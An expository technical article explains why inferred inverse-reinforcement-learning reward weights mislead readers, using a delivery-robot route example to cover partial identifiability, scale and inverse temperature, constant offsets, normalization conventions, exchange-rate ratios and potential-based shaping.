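# Why raw inferred reward weights mislead human readers

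## What an inferred reward weight is and when two rewards are equivalent

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes, and IRL assumes that the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a machine, seeks a high total. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL is useful where people can demonstrate a task but struggle to write down its reward function. Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), because it is hard to specify exactly how a driver should weigh one consideration against another.

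Ng and Russell had set out the problem four years earlier in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), with two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example and finding out what a natural system is optimizing. The second is much harder because the inferred reward itself has to be right, while teaching only requires the resulting behaviour to be good.

Much of the applied work on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) concerns routes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL alongside dynamic discrete choice, an older related field in econometrics. It reports that Ziebart and colleagues predicted nearly 80% of held-out taxi routes in Pittsburgh, and that a team working with Google Maps data fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Nobody can read that many parameters, but many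 rewards have only a handful of named features with one weight each, and a researcher can show such a list to an expert and ask whether the weights look right. The value of the expert's answer depends on how many other lists would have explained the behaviour equally well.

### Steps, totals and weights

Suppose a small delivery robot has to cross a building. Its *state* is where it is and where the people around it are. Its *action* is the direction it moves in for the next second. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment's *dynamics* give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The states, actions, dynamics and a reward function together make up a *Markov decision process*.

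The *return* is the total reward along a route. Most of the theory gives later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 that falls ten steps from now counts as 0.35. The robot does not discount (γ = 1), and its return stays finite because every trip ends at the goal.

A *feature* is a measured property of a step. The robot has four: metres travelled, seconds elapsed, people passed closely, and progress, which is the number of metres by which the straight-line distance to the goal shrinks. A linear reward multiplies each feature φ by a *weight* w and adds up the results:

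R(s, a, s′) = w·φ(s, a, s′) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

where s is the state, a the action and s′ the next state. Because everything here is a sum, the return of a whole route is just the weights times the route's feature totals. For a policy that involves chance one uses the average totals, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, call the feature expectation. So as far as a linear reward is concerned, a route is four numbers and nothing else.

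Suppose the start and the goal are 10 metres apart and the robot always moves at 1 metre per second. Route A goes straight there, covering 10 metres in 10 seconds, and passes 2 people closely. Route B goes round them, covering 14 metres in 14 seconds, and passes nobody closely. Suppose too that the robot's true weights on metres, seconds, people and progress are W1 = (0, −1, −3, 0). Then A's total reward is −10 − 6 = −16 and B's is −14, so the robot should take B.

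People who see a list like W1 tend to draw four conclusions from it. They take the *sign* of a weight to show whether the robot seeks or avoids the feature, so here it avoids both time and close passes. They take the *size* to show how strongly it does so, and the *rank* of the weights to show that people matter more to the robot than seconds do. They read the *ratio*, 3 to 1, as an exchange rate: the robot will take up to three extra seconds to avoid one close pass. The exchange rate is probably the most useful of these because readers can use it to make a prediction and check it. Route B takes four extra seconds and avoids two close passes, for which the robot would accept up to six seconds, so it should choose B by a margin of two seconds.

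Research papers encourage this sort of reading. For example, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) simulates one expert who likes walking on grass and another who likes rocks, and plots the weights recovered for each terrain next to the true ones. A reviewer of real behaviour has no true weights to compare with the recovered ones.

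### How IRL arrives at the numbers

One approach is to match feature totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from the expert's average totals and keeps a pool of candidate policies. Each round, it finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every candidate by the widest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights to the pool. It stops when the margin falls below a small tolerance ε and returns the policy whose totals are closest to the expert's.

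Gammelli and colleagues explain why this works. If the average totals of two policies lie within ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε under any weight vector of length at most 1, including the true one. So the robot does almost as well as the expert. This holds whether or not the fitted weights are the true weights, so the guarantee covers only the robot's behaviour.

The other approach treats the demonstrator as noisy and looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Under the usual model, which goes by the name of Boltzmann, the probability of a route is

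P(route) = exp(β × return of the route) / sum of exp(β × return) over all available routes

Here β, the *inverse temperature*, sets how consistent we assume the demonstrator is. A demonstrator with a higher β chooses the better option more reliably. The value of β also affects the size of the fitted weights, so we keep it at 1 for now. Under W1, route B has a reward 2 higher than route A, and a demonstrator choosing only between A and B takes B about 88% of the time.

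Shah and colleagues note that, for this model, the gradient of the log-likelihood is the feature totals in the demonstrations minus the totals that the current weights predict. Fitting raises a feature's weight when the demonstrations contain more of it than predicted and lowers the weight when they contain less, until the totals agree. Maximizing likelihood is therefore another way of matching feature totals, and Rawat and Rust show that matching the totals while keeping the policy otherwise as random as possible gives the same answer.

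Suppose the data contain only choices between A and B, with B chosen 88% of the time, and the reward has only two features, seconds and people. With both weights starting at zero, the model gives A and B equal probability, which means an average of 12 seconds and 1 close pass per trip. The demonstrations average about 13.5 seconds and 0.24 passes. Because they take more time and include fewer close passes than the model predicts, the fit raises the weight on seconds and lowers the weight on people. It converges to +0.4 for seconds and −0.2 for people. With these weights A earns 3.6 and B earns 5.6, which gives B a lead of 2 and an 88% share, exactly as under the true weights.

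The fit is perfect, but the weight on seconds has the wrong sign. Nobody would fit a reward to a single pair of routes, but the example shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee a correct sign.

### When two rewards are equivalent

In 2000, Ng and Russell noted a more extreme case, in which every step has a reward of zero and every behaviour is therefore optimal, including the expert's. *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to their work, describes how they responded by turning IRL into an optimization problem, with an extra criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit. This excludes trivial answers, but it also makes the inferred reward depend partly on the designer's choice of criterion.

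Noisy choices are enough to rule out the zero reward, under which the robot would take A and B equally often, but they do not rule out every trivial reward. Rawat and Rust point out that one can always set an action's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. For the robot, this gives B a reward of −0.13 and A a reward of −2.13. The gap is 2, so the fit is again perfect, but this reward only restates the behaviour and includes nothing about seconds or people.

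This happens because behaviour supplies fewer independent numbers than there are unknown rewards. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions per state has 400 state-action pairs, each with an unknown reward. The behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four action probabilities in each state must add up to one. According to Rawat and Rust, the usual remedies are to assume that the reward of one action in each state is known, or to give the reward a form with few parameters. A linear reward with four weights is an example of the second remedy, and a few hundred choices would seem to be plenty to determine four numbers.

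This condition is generally called *partial identifiability*, meaning that even unlimited data narrow the reward only to a set of candidates. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes this set by treating a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data that reward would produce. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), and the division of all possible rewards into these groups is called the *invariance partition* of f. With enough data, a learning algorithm can find the right group, but it has no evidence for choosing among the rewards in that group.

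The partition depends on the kind of data. A perfectly optimal robot always takes B, so an observer can infer that B is better. If a noisy robot takes B 88% of the time, the observer can also infer how much better B is, provided that the noise follows the Boltzmann model and β is known. The noisy demonstrator therefore generally narrows the reward down further than the perfect one.

Skalse and colleagues apply the same construction to the *uses* of a reward. If g is whatever one wants to compute from the reward, the ambiguity is harmless when g is the same for every reward in a group. Most of the data sources they study meet this condition when g is an optimal policy for the environment that the data came from, so an engineer who only wants a working robot can often ignore the ambiguity.

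But now let g be the sign of the weight on seconds. A reviewer can read this sign directly from the list, but it need not be constant within a group. In the hand-made fit above, the same group included weights of −1 and +0.4. The central difficulty with reading raw weights is that an engineer can tolerate this ambiguity and a reader can't.

Two rewards are "equivalent" if they lead to the same choices, but this definition is also incomplete unless it specifies *where* the choices must match. There are three possibilities, some much stronger than others.

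Some rewards lead to the same choices in every environment, whatever the floor plan and however the robot's actions turn out. If an agent always takes the best option, doubling every weight doesn't change its choices. Neither does potential-based shaping, which adds a bonus for moving between states according to a fixed formula. No experiment on such an agent's behaviour could distinguish these rewards.

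Two rewards can be equivalent in one environment but not in another. Suppose a robot can take a side corridor where someone is standing half of the time. One reward gives a penalty of 3 if the robot meets the person and no penalty if the corridor is empty. Another gives a penalty of 1.5 either way. The average penalty is the same, so in this building the two rewards always lead to the same choices. Now suppose the robot moves to a building where the corridor is occupied nine times out of ten and the way around carries a penalty of 2. Under the first reward, the corridor's average penalty is 2.7, so the robot should go around. Under the second, it is still 1.5, so the robot should take the corridor.

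Skalse and colleagues prove a severe version of this. For any average values we choose, there is a reward that matches the true one perfectly in the old environment but has those values in the new environment wherever the dynamics differ. The result requires that the reward can depend on the next state, as it does in the corridor.

Two rewards may be equivalent **only on the observed data**, as the two-feature fit and the true weights are. They agree about routes A and B but disagree about a third route that takes 12 seconds and passes nobody. This route scores 2 higher than B under the true weights and 0.8 lower under the fitted ones. More data would help if they included routes that distinguish the two rewards, but they often don't, because demonstrators only go where they want to go. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited demonstrations from an optimal agent leave the reward almost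 unconstrained in states the agent never visits. The main restriction is that going to those states must not score higher than what the agent did.

Agreement in every environment implies agreement in any particular one, which in turn implies agreement on data from it. None of this works backwards. Real projects are also worse off than the theorems, which assume unlimited data and a demonstrator who follows the model exactly. (The theorems assume a discount factor strictly below 1 as well, so they do not carry over word for word to the undiscounted robot, but its sums are small enough to check by hand.)

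### A second list for the same robot

The robot's observer now has better data: many routes from the start to the goal, which vary in length and crowding but are all travelled at 1 metre per second. An IRL algorithm fits all four weights and returns W2 = (−3, +2, −3, +5).

| | Metres | Seconds | People | Progress | Return under W1 | Return under W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 10 | 2 | 10 | −16 | 34 |
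| Route B | 14 | 14 | 0 | 10 | −14 | 36 |

Route B scores 2 higher than Route A under both lists, so the noisy-choice model gives it the same 88% chance of being chosen. For any two routes in the data, the difference in reward is the same under W1 and W2. The extra routes that would have revealed the wrong sign in the two-feature fit would not help distinguish W1 from W2.

A reviewer who saw only W2 would object to several of its weights. The largest is on progress, which has zero weight under W1. Travelling a metre appears to be penalized as much as brushing past a stranger. The strangest weight is the +2 on seconds, which appears to reward the robot for taking longer, although the true reward penalizes every second of the trip.

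## Why the size of a weight depends on scale, units and normalization

Readers can't take even W1, the robot's true reward, at face value. W1 puts −1 on each second and −3 on each person passed closely. Weights of −10 and −30 could describe the same behaviour, as could −60 and −3 if time were measured in minutes. The size of the weights depends on how consistent the analyst assumes the robot to be, on the units of the features, and on any rescaling done before the list was printed.

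### Multiplying the whole reward

Doubling every weight in W1 gives (0, −2, −6, 0). Route A's total falls from −16 to −32 and route B's from −14 to −28. B still has the higher total, and the robot will still accept up to three extra seconds to avoid one close pass.

The same is true of any policy in any environment. A policy's expected return is a sum of step rewards, each multiplied by a probability and a discount factor, so multiplying every step reward by c also multiplies the expected return by c. If c is positive, the ranking of policies stays the same. If c is zero, all policies become equal, and if c is negative, the ranking is reversed. Skalse and colleagues call multiplying rewards by a positive c *positive linear scaling*.

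An observer who watches a perfectly optimal robot therefore learns nothing about the overall size of its weights, however long the observation lasts. Error-free rankings of routes don't help, and neither do choices between gambles. Suppose the robot can have route B for certain, or toss a coin between route A and the clear 12-second route from the previous section. B is worth −14, and the coin toss is worth the average of −16 and −12, which is also −14, so the robot is indifferent. The observer can infer that the step from A up to B is as large as the step from B up to the 12-second route. But both steps are 2 under W1 and 4 under the doubled weights, so the robot's indifference can't show which weights it has. Skalse and colleagues show that even complete knowledge of such preferences does not determine the scale, which is the classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory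 applied to rewards.

### Strong preferences and consistent choices look alike

Noisy choices seem to offer a way out, because the robot's error rate depends on how far apart the options are. When only A and B are available, the Boltzmann model gives

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × lead of B over A))

With the assumed consistency β at 1, doubling the weights raises B's lead from 2 to 4 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

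But a robot with the original weights and a β of 2 also chooses B with probability 0.98. An observer who sees the robot choose B 98% of the time can't tell whether its weights for time and people are twice as large or it makes fewer mistakes. Observing more routes would not help, because β and the weights enter the formula only as a product. The fit estimates that product, and the usual practice of setting β to 1 attributes all of it to the weights.

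Econometricians who study discrete choices met this problem long before IRL existed. Unlike the Boltzmann model, theirs assumes that a person always takes the option with the highest utility, but the analyst can compute only part of that utility from measured features, so the rest looks random. If the hidden parts are independent draws from the same bell-like Gumbel (type I extreme value) distribution, the choice probabilities follow the same exponential formula as the Boltzmann model. Econometricians call this the *multinomial logit* model, and its *scale parameter*, usually written µ, plays the same role as β.

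If we multiply both the measured and the hidden parts of every utility by the same positive number, the person takes the same option every time. Utility therefore has no natural unit, and the analyst has to set one. Fixing µ at 1 does this by setting the spread of the hidden part. TFResource's course chapter *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of the hidden part as π²/(6µ²), so its standard deviation is about 1.28 at µ = 1 and 0.64 at µ = 2. A weight of −3 on people, fitted at µ = 1, means less than most readers of a weight list assume. It means only that one close pass lowers an option's reward by about 2.3 standard deviations of whatever the analyst failed to measure.

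*Derivation of the logit model*, a short teaching note by Bierlaire, makes the same point about products and warns that the scale parameter still exists even if the data don't identify it, and that it matters when somebody applies the model in a specific context. As the parameter approaches zero, all options become equally likely whatever the weights are, and as it grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Someone who copies W1 into a simulator with β = 0.1 will see the robot take B only 55% of the time, while with β = 10 it will almost never take A.

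Comparing published scale values also requires checking the formula. Bierlaire multiplies utilities by µ, so a larger µ means less noise. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route-choice models and IRL, divides by µ, so a larger µ means more noise. Rawat and Rust divide by σ and use β for the discount factor.

It is also unclear what β measures. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the econometric model and the maximum-entropy version of IRL are the same when the hidden part has unit scale and the bonus for random behaviour has a weight of 1. In the first model, the agent responds to things the analyst can't see, while in the second it deliberately randomizes. The analyst can't distinguish the two using records of states and actions. But Tran and colleagues point out that different interpretations of the randomness lead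 to different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

So a low β may reflect a missing feature rather than a careless robot. For example, the robot may avoid wet floors, but nobody recorded where the floors were wet. If the analyst adds a feature for wet floors and fits the reward again, the reward explains more of the behaviour, and the weights on seconds and people will generally grow even though the robot hasn't changed.

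### Comparing weights between groups

The confound misleads readers most when they compare two lists of weights. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025), a set of course slides, warns that the scale is specific to each data set, so estimated coefficients cannot be compared across studies. Hess and Train (2017) describe the same effect between individuals, where people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model have smaller coefficients on everything inside it.

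Suppose the fitted weights on seconds and close passes to people are −1 and −3 for a fleet of delivery robots in one building, and −0.5 and −1.5 for a fleet in another. Both fleets give up three seconds to avoid one close pass, but a reviewer who compared only the sizes of the weights might wrongly conclude that the second fleet is half as considerate towards people. A β half as large would account for the whole difference, and β might be smaller in the second building because more of what influences the robots there is left out of the features.

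If the second fleet's weights had been −1 and −1.5, a difference in β could not have explained them, because β scales all the weights by the same factor. That fleet would give up only 1.5 seconds to avoid a close pass. A change in the weights' proportions therefore suggests a real difference in the fleets' trade-offs, provided that the rest of the model is right, whereas scaling all the weights by the same factor is ambiguous.

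Tran and colleagues note that travellers can differ in their rewards, beliefs, constraints or the scale of the noise in their choices. In some route-choice models, the noise scale can also vary from one link of the network to the next. If the robot behaves more erratically in the lobby than in the corridors, weights fitted separately to the two areas will differ in size even though its preferences are the same in both.

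### When the data fix the scale

A Boltzmann-noisy agent's behaviour determines the scale of its reward only if β is known. Skalse and colleagues take β as given when they prove that such an agent's policy determines the reward up to two kinds of change, neither of which is positive scaling. The same holds for noisy comparisons between routes. If β is unknown, multiplying the reward by any positive c and dividing β by c leaves the behaviour exactly the same.

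| What the analyst has | Does it fix the scale? |
|---|---|
| Choices of a perfectly optimal robot | No |
| Error-free rankings of routes | No |
| Preferences between gambles over routes | No |
| Boltzmann-noisy choices or comparisons, β known | Yes |
| Boltzmann-noisy choices or comparisons, β unknown | No |
| An exact numerical return for every route | Yes, in the units of the returns |

Skalse and colleagues caution that, even when β is known, the size of the weights is inferred from the precise form of the noise and from unlimited data, which give the exact probability of each choice. With many other kinds of noise, the size could not be inferred. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that human data differ observably from data simulated under the standard assumptions. So with human demonstrators, the analyst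 infers the size of the weights from an assumption that is probably at least a little wrong.

We could try to measure β separately by giving the robot a task whose reward we know. If it takes an option with a lead of 2 in 88% of trials, β is 1 on that task. But we still have to assume β stays the same on the task we care about, where the robot may be busier or the features may leave out more.

None of this matters much to an engineer. Skalse and Abate show that under the Boltzmann model, a wrong β still yields a reward that ranks policies correctly, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes the model as robust to arbitrary errors in β. This is because the fitted reward equals the true reward multiplied by the ratio of the true β to the assumed β. If the true β is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, W1 doubles, but a planner will still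 choose the same best route.

The assumed β also affects how certain the results look. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (2022) reports simulations that compare a fitted β, a default of 1 and the true value. The best-fitting reward may be the same for different assumed values, but a higher β concentrates the probability on a smaller set of rewards. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the route example, suppose the robot takes A once. Under the true weights, this has a probability of 12% at β = 1, 1.8% at β = 2 and about 0.005% at β = 5. An analyst who assumed β = 5 could reject the true weights because of a single lapse. Narrow error bars around a weight may therefore result more from a high assumed β than from good data.

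### Adding a constant to every step

The other simple change to a reward is to add a constant. Adding 100 to the totals of both A and B doesn't affect the choice, because the choice depends only on the difference between them. Rawat and Rust state that the same is true of sequential decisions, where the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends on the difference between their long-run values, so the overall level can't be inferred from the probabilities.

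But a reward function gives a number to each *step*, and routes can have different numbers of steps. If each step lasts one second and we add a constant k to its reward, route A's total changes by 10k and route B's by 14k, so B's lead changes from 2 to 2 + 4k.

| Constant added per step | Route A | Route B | Probability of B at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16 | −14 | 0.88 |
| +1 | −6 | 0 | 0.998 |
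| −1 | −26 | −28 | 0.12 |

Subtracting 1 from every step's reward reverses the robot's preference. Every step lasts one second, so adding k to each step's reward is the same as adding k to the weight on seconds. With k = +2, that weight becomes +1, and the robot gains by taking longer. It would do best never to arrive, because without discounting it could collect unlimited reward by driving in circles. The noisy-choice model then fails too. Tran and colleagues point out that the formula for route probabilities needs rewards that rule out infinitely attractive loops, because otherwise the sum over all available routes is infinite.

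The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length. Suppose each trip counts as 20 seconds, and a robot that arrives early waits at the goal and keeps receiving k until the time is up. Then every route gains 20k and the differences between routes stay the same. The same is true of tasks that never end, if rewards are discounted. A constant k then adds k/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, which is 10 for k = 1 and γ = 0.9. In Kang's note, for example, if the hidden part of the reward has a non-zero average, all the long-run values shift by the same amount and the policy doesn't change.

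Whether a constant is harmless can therefore depend on what the software does when the robot arrives. Skalse and colleagues define a terminal state as one where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. Under this definition, the robot stops receiving the constant once it arrives, so the length of the trip matters even though the episode is formally infinite.

If every route in the data took 14 seconds, the weight on seconds could be −1, 0 or +5 without changing the robot's observed choices. A reviewer who saw the +5 would therefore have no reason to conclude that the robot likes delay. An engineer who used this reward in a building where routes take different times could get very strange behaviour.

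One common kind of rescaling also adds a constant, which is easy to miss. Under W1, an ordinary step earns −1 and a step with one close pass earns −4. To make these rewards run from 0 to 1, we add 4 and divide by 3. Route A then has eight steps worth 1 and two worth 0, assuming it passes the two people on separate steps, so it earns 8. Route B earns 14 and still beats Route A, but a clear route of 30 seconds, previously by far the worst of the three at −30, now earns 30 and beats both. The ranking changes because of the added 4, not the division by 3, since adding 4 makes each ordinary step earn a positive reward and the robot therefore gains by taking longer.

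### The same preferences in different units

The remaining ways of changing a weight change only how the author prints the reward, not the reward itself. Each line below describes the same robot, with the same trade-off between time and people. The last four lines show each weight multiplied by a measure of how much its feature varies between routes A and B. SD stands for standard deviation.

| Convention | Time | People |
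|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, time in seconds | −1 | −3 |
| Raw weights, time in minutes | −60 | −3 |
| Absolute shares, time in seconds | 25% | 75% |
| Absolute shares, time in minutes | 95% | 5% |
| Unit length, time in seconds | −0.32 | −0.95 |
| Unit length, time in minutes | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| Weight × SD, routes of 10 s and 14 s | −2 | −3 |
| Weight × SD, routes of 10 s and 30 s | −10 | −3 |
| Weight × range, routes of 10 s and 14 s | −4 | −6 |
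| Weight × range, routes of 10 s and 30 s | −20 | −6 |

Changing the unit of time changes the weight on time without changing the reward. A penalty of 1 per second is a penalty of 60 per minute. Route A takes a sixth of a minute, so its time penalty is still 10. But the weight on time is now 20 times the weight on people, whereas before it was a third of it. Neither ranking is the true one, because seconds and people are different kinds of thing. An author can put either feature at the top of the list by choosing a large enough or small enough unit of time.

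**Absolute shares.** Authors often divide each weight by the sum of the absolute values so that the results add up to 100%. This removes the overall scale, including β, and makes the results easy to read. The percentages look like measures of importance, but they still depend on the units. People account for 75% of the total with time in seconds and 5% with time in minutes. The shares also depend on which other features are included. If the analyst adds a feature for battery use with a weight of −4, the share for people drops from 75% to 37.5%, although the robot would still accept the same three-second delay to avoid each close pass. Shares also lose the signs of the weights unless the author reports them separately.

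**Sum to one.** Dividing by the ordinary sum instead, with the signs kept, can give a worse result. W1 sums to −4, and dividing by −4 turns −1 and −3 into +0.25 and +0.75. These sum to one, but the two penalties have become rewards. Route A now earns 4 and route B earns 3.5, so the robot's preference has reversed. W2 has strange signs but already sums to one, so the division leaves it unchanged. If its weight on progress were 4 instead of 5, its sum would be zero and the division would be impossible.

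The usual way to avoid this is to allow only non-negative weights and have the analyst decide beforehand whether each feature counts as good or bad. That is reasonable when everyone agrees about the signs, but it means a reviewer can't learn anything about the signs from the list. This limitation is relevant to an intensive-care study discussed later, whose weights sum to one.

**Unit length.** The author divides each weight by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is √10 ≈ 3.16 for W1. This keeps the signs and the ratios between the weights but loses their overall size. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm imposes a similar limit during the fit by searching among weight vectors of length at most 1. Like shares, the normalized weights depend on the units.

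Setting the length of the weights to 1 doesn't change the model's predictions as long as β can be adjusted to compensate. At β = 3.16, the unit-length weights give B its usual 88%. But if the analyst also fixes β at 1, the same weights give B only 65%. Fixing both assumes that the robot is fairly inconsistent, and if the data don't fit that assumption, the fitting process distorts the proportions between the weights to compensate. A penalty on large weights during fitting can have a similar effect, and readers are less likely to know about it.

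Statisticians often deal with units by measuring each feature in standard deviations. Routes A and B take 10 and 14 seconds, which gives a standard deviation of 2 seconds around the average of 12. They pass 2 and 0 people, which gives a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation gives 2 for time and 3 for people. Switching from seconds to minutes doesn't change these numbers, because the weight on time becomes 60 times larger and the standard deviation of time becomes 60 times smaller.

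The standardized weights no longer depend on the units, but they now depend on the routes. Suppose building work lengthens route B to 30 seconds. The standard deviation of time is now 10 seconds, and the standardized weights are 10 for time and 3 for people. The ranking has reversed even though the robot's preferences are the same.

Standardized weights are useful for measuring how much the differences in time, or in close passes, between these particular routes contribute to the choice. When a detour adds 20 seconds, time does matter more to the decision. But the weights don't measure what the robot values. Authors should also say which routes they used to standardize the weights, since the spread among the available routes can differ from the spread among those the robot took.

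Standardizing usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If the analyst standardizes per-step features, the subtraction adds a constant to the reward for every step, with the consequences described above for trips of different lengths. In the route example, every step lasts exactly one second, so subtracting the average makes the seconds feature zero everywhere, and the fitted reward can no longer penalize time directly.

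**Range scaling** multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature's highest and lowest values. The result is the largest effect the feature can have on a choice within the set. For A and B, it is 4 for time and 6 for people. Like standardized weights, these numbers keep the signs and don't depend on units, but they depend entirely on the most extreme routes. Adding a 60-second route that the robot would never take raises the figure for time from 4 to 50.

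All these conventions concern the scale of the weights or the units of the features. (The econometricians' remedy of fixing one action's reward in each state restricts much more than the scale and makes more sense alongside potential-based shaping.)

### Trade-offs survive rescaling

The best way to remove the scale is probably to divide by one of the weights. For W1, dividing the weight on people by the weight on seconds gives the exchange rate of 3 seconds per close pass. Multiplying both weights by a constant, or changing β, doesn't change this ratio. With time in minutes, the ratio is 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05 minutes per person, which is also 3 seconds. The unit-length weights give 0.95 ÷ 0.32, or 3 after rounding. For the standardized weights, we first have to divide each weight by its feature's standard deviation. With the 30-second route, this gives 10 ÷ 10 = 1 per second for time and 3 ÷ 1 =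 3 per person for people, so the ratio is again 3 seconds per person. A reader can do this only if the author has stated the units and the standard deviations, and can't recover the trade-off from "time 10, people 3" alone.

The ratio predicts which detours the robot should accept, but not how often it will accept them, because that depends on β and the overall size of the weights.

Transport economists rely on ratios of this kind. In *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, Small and Verhoef (2007) single out travellers' willingness to pay for shorter travel times as being of special interest to policy. In a simple linear model, this is the coefficient on time divided by the coefficient on cost. The result is an amount of money per hour, which people can compare between studies, unlike the coefficients themselves.

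Tran and colleagues attach two conditions to this calculation. The first is a scale normalization, without which the model has no definite coefficients to divide. The second is exogeneity, which means that factors left out of the model must not vary systematically with time or cost. If the robot's longer routes also tend to have smoother floors, and the features don't include the floor, the weight on seconds will absorb part of the benefit of smoothness. The penalty on time will then look smaller than it is, and the robot will appear to give up more seconds per person than it really would.

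Ratios can also be very imprecise. If the weight on people is exactly −3 but the data place the weight on seconds anywhere between −0.1 and −1.9, the trade-off could be between 1.6 and 30 seconds. If the range for the weight on seconds included zero, the trade-off would have no upper limit, and even its sign would be uncertain. It is therefore best to divide by a weight that the data determine well.

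Changing the scale, units or normalization cannot make W2 = (−3, +2, −3, +5) imply a trade-off of three seconds per person. Its weights on people and seconds have opposite signs, so their ratio implies that the robot would need compensation for *saving* time. All of these changes, apart from dividing by a negative sum, multiply each weight by a positive number, which preserves its sign. Yet W2 predicts the same choices between the observed routes as W1.

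The reason is that W2 differs from W1 in ways that affect several weights at once. The robot always moves at 1 metre per second, so each extra second comes with an extra metre, and the data determine only the sum of the two weights. That sum is −3 + 2 = −1 under W2 and 0 − 1 = −1 under W1. The trade-off of three seconds per person still holds if "a second" means a second of travel, but a reader who divides one printed weight by another will miss it. Every route in the data also ends 10 metres closer to the goal than it began, so a weight of +5 on progress adds 50 to each route and doesn't affect which one the robot takes.

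## Potential-based shaping and the weights it changes

The +5 on progress in W2 is *potential-based shaping*, a change to the reward that never affects what the agent chooses. Shaping began as a training aid. An agent that earns nothing until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so engineers add small bonuses along the way. These bonuses can backfire. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a learning agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalize it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

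Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), whose theorem Klassen presents, worked out which bonuses are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and add the following to the reward of each step:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that this bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the original reward and dynamics. Any other form of bonus changes them for at least one combination of reward and environment. The intuition for the undiscounted case, given in course slides from Brown University (2024), is that the bonus must add up to zero around any cycle. Otherwise, the agent may be able to gain extra reward by repeating a cycle, as the bicycle did.

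### Why the potentials cancel

Suppose a route passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. With discounting, the bonuses along it add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last terms remain. If the route goes on forever and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero because γⁿ does. If the route stops at a terminal state, the last term is zero because the definition requires Φ to be zero there. In both cases, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀).

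The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank. The dynamics affect which intermediate states the agent visits, but the potentials of those states have cancelled.

An observer can't detect shaping from noisy choices either. In any state s, shaping lowers the long-run value of every available action by the same amount, Φ(s), and a Boltzmann-noisy agent's choices depend only on the differences between those values. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for agents that earn a bonus for behaving randomly.

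The potential can even contain the agent's whole plan. Klassen points out that if Φ(s) is the best return available from s, the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero in every state, which makes learning easy. On average, the best action in each state then earns zero and every other action earns less. But these rewards are a poor description of what the agent wants, because a step that is only a means to the goal earns the same average reward as the step that reaches it.

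### The weight on progress

The robot doesn't discount, so γ is 1. The potential is −5 times the straight-line distance to the goal. A step that takes the robot from d metres away to d′ metres away earns a bonus of 5d − 5d′, which is 5 times its progress toward the goal. The potential is −50 at the start and 0 at the goal, which is why every route gains 50.

Any other weight k on progress likewise adds 10k to the value of every route. With k = 100, routes A and B would be worth 984 and 986. With k = −5, the reward would seem to penalize the robot for approaching its goal, but the robot would still choose B 88% of the time.

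All of this relies on the trip ending at the goal. For the undiscounted case, Klassen requires a final state that the agent can't leave and that gives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach it. Suppose there is a charging point 6 metres along route A, before either of the two people, and the robot is free to end its trip there. Under W1, stopping there is worth −6, which beats both complete routes, so the robot would never deliver anything. With a weight of +5 on progress, stopping there is worth 24 and route B is worth 36, so the robot takes route B. The weight now affects behaviour because the potential is −20 at a place where trips can end, and shaping requires it to be zero there. If the robot always chose route B over stopping at the charging point, we could infer that its weight on progress was more than 2. Before interpreting a weight like this one, a reviewer should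 therefore check where else the trips could have ended.

Discounting also breaks the cancellation. With a potential of −kd, the shaping term is k(d − γd′), which isn't quite k times the progress. Rearranging gives

k(d − d′) = shaping term − k(1 − γ)d′

A weight of k on plain progress is equivalent to shaping plus a penalty at each step for the distance that remains. At γ = 0.9 and k = 5, that penalty is 0.5 per second for every remaining metre.

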